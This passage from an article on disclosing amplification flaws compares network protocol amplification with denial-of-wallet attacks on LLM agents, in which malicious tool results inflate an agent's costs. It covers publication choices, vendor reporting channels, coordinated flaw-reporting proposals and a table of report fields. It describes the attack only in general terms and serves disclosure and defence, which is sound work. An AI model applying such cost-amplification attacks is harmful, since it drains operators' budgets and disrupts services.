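Vulnerability databases record amplification elsewhere, in the weakness type. The GCVE (2024) entry for the loop attacks classifies them as network amplification. It also includes CISA's assessment that attackers could automate the attack and that there was no known exploitation. The classification helps an administrator find all flaws of the same kind, but a protocol that doubles traffic would get the same label as one that multiplies it by 500.

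### What agent researchers publish

In research on agents, the sensitive material is the text of the malicious tool results and the code that produces them; there is no equivalent of a list of vulnerable addresses. Zhang and colleagues privately notified the model providers and the developers of agent software, then published their paper while those reports were still under review. They withheld the code, experimental data and attack material because of the risk of misuse. They published the rest because others could plausibly discover the attack independently and because they judged that the benefit to defenders outweighed the remaining risk.

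Other researchers have released more. Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, and several later studies have run it, added to its tasks and found weaknesses in its scoring. Pan and colleagues released the code for their study of loops, although many of the machines they had found were unlikely ever to be fixed.

Withholding everything also hurts defenders, because outsiders can't check the factor of 14,293 or test the proposed spending limits on their own agents. Attacking is easier than checking the results, since the paper describes six types of attack in general terms and an attacker needs only one version that works. Withholding the details probably does more to stop unskilled attackers than skilled ones.

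Researchers could publish more without giving away the attack. They could release the token counts for each call, which contain none of the malicious text but are enough to recalculate every Cost Amplification Factor in the study. The code for the host's limits is mainly useful to defenders, though an attacker could also use it to practise staying below those limits. Researchers could share the attack material with other research teams on request, much as Kührer and colleagues shared addresses only with people they trusted.

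### Where to send a report

Many AI companies have no clear place to send such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64 per cent had a reporting channel, and 18 per cent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Companies also tended to update their policies only after a risk had appeared in research papers and real incidents. The Flesch case suggests that even companies with a reporting channel may be hard to reach, since OpenAI had several.

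It is less clear whether these companies accept reports about cost or resource use. Policies most consistently accept vulnerabilities in AI systems (91 per cent) and most often exclude issues with AI features (50 per cent). These percentages must cover only policies that address the question, since 91 per cent exceeds the share of vendors with a channel. A denial-of-wallet attack could fall into either category, because a missing spending limit looks like a vulnerability, while keeping old tool results is a feature that agents need.

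Bug bounties pay researchers for reports but often prohibit denial-of-service tests on live systems because the tests can disrupt other customers. A researcher may therefore be allowed to report an amplification flaw but not to measure it. Lee and colleagues avoided commercial models for a similar reason.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose changes that would help with several of these problems. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, introduce it as the work of 34 authors from fields that include machine learning, security and law. There are three main proposals:

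1. Researchers would use a standard form for reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in its workshop version, describes a form that lets companies sort reports quickly.
2. Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, including other companies whose models have it too.

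The third proposal, a coordination centre, suits denial-of-wallet attacks particularly well. Zhang and colleagues found high amplification factors in several companies' models, and the best place to repair the flaw is the host, which often comes from yet another developer. Without a centre, researchers have to find and contact each company or developer themselves. A legal promise would matter most for tests on live services, but researchers would also need a spending limit and permission to use the capacity. None of the three proposals would make a company repair a flaw that costs it nothing.

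### Facts to include in a report

A standard form for disclosing amplification flaws would need a few fields that ordinary security reports don't have. The published reports on these flaws differ in which of these fields they cover.

| Report | System and version | Test conditions | Reference quantity | Absolute effect | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, table of protocols | Protocol only | Type of request, for most entries | Payload bytes of the request | None | General advice |
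| Flesch, crawler flaw | Online service, dated 10 January 2025 | One request with 50 links | One request | 50 requests; no measured damage | Open at first, later disabled |
| CERT/CC, loop attacks | Some products and versions | Two vulnerable servers and a forged address | None, since the loop has no fixed end | None | Listed by vendor |
| Zhang and colleagues, denial of wallet | Model identifiers, but not all settings | Type of attack; turn limits missing for the main sessions | First input of the session | Up to $3.40 per session | Reports under review |

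The version of an online service is hard to state because the company can change the service overnight without giving it a new version number. The test date is the best substitute, and it also shows how old the repair status is. CISA's table still lists an average factor of 556.9 for NTP, without noting that more than 90% of the servers that could return a client list had stopped doing so by the end of February 2014.
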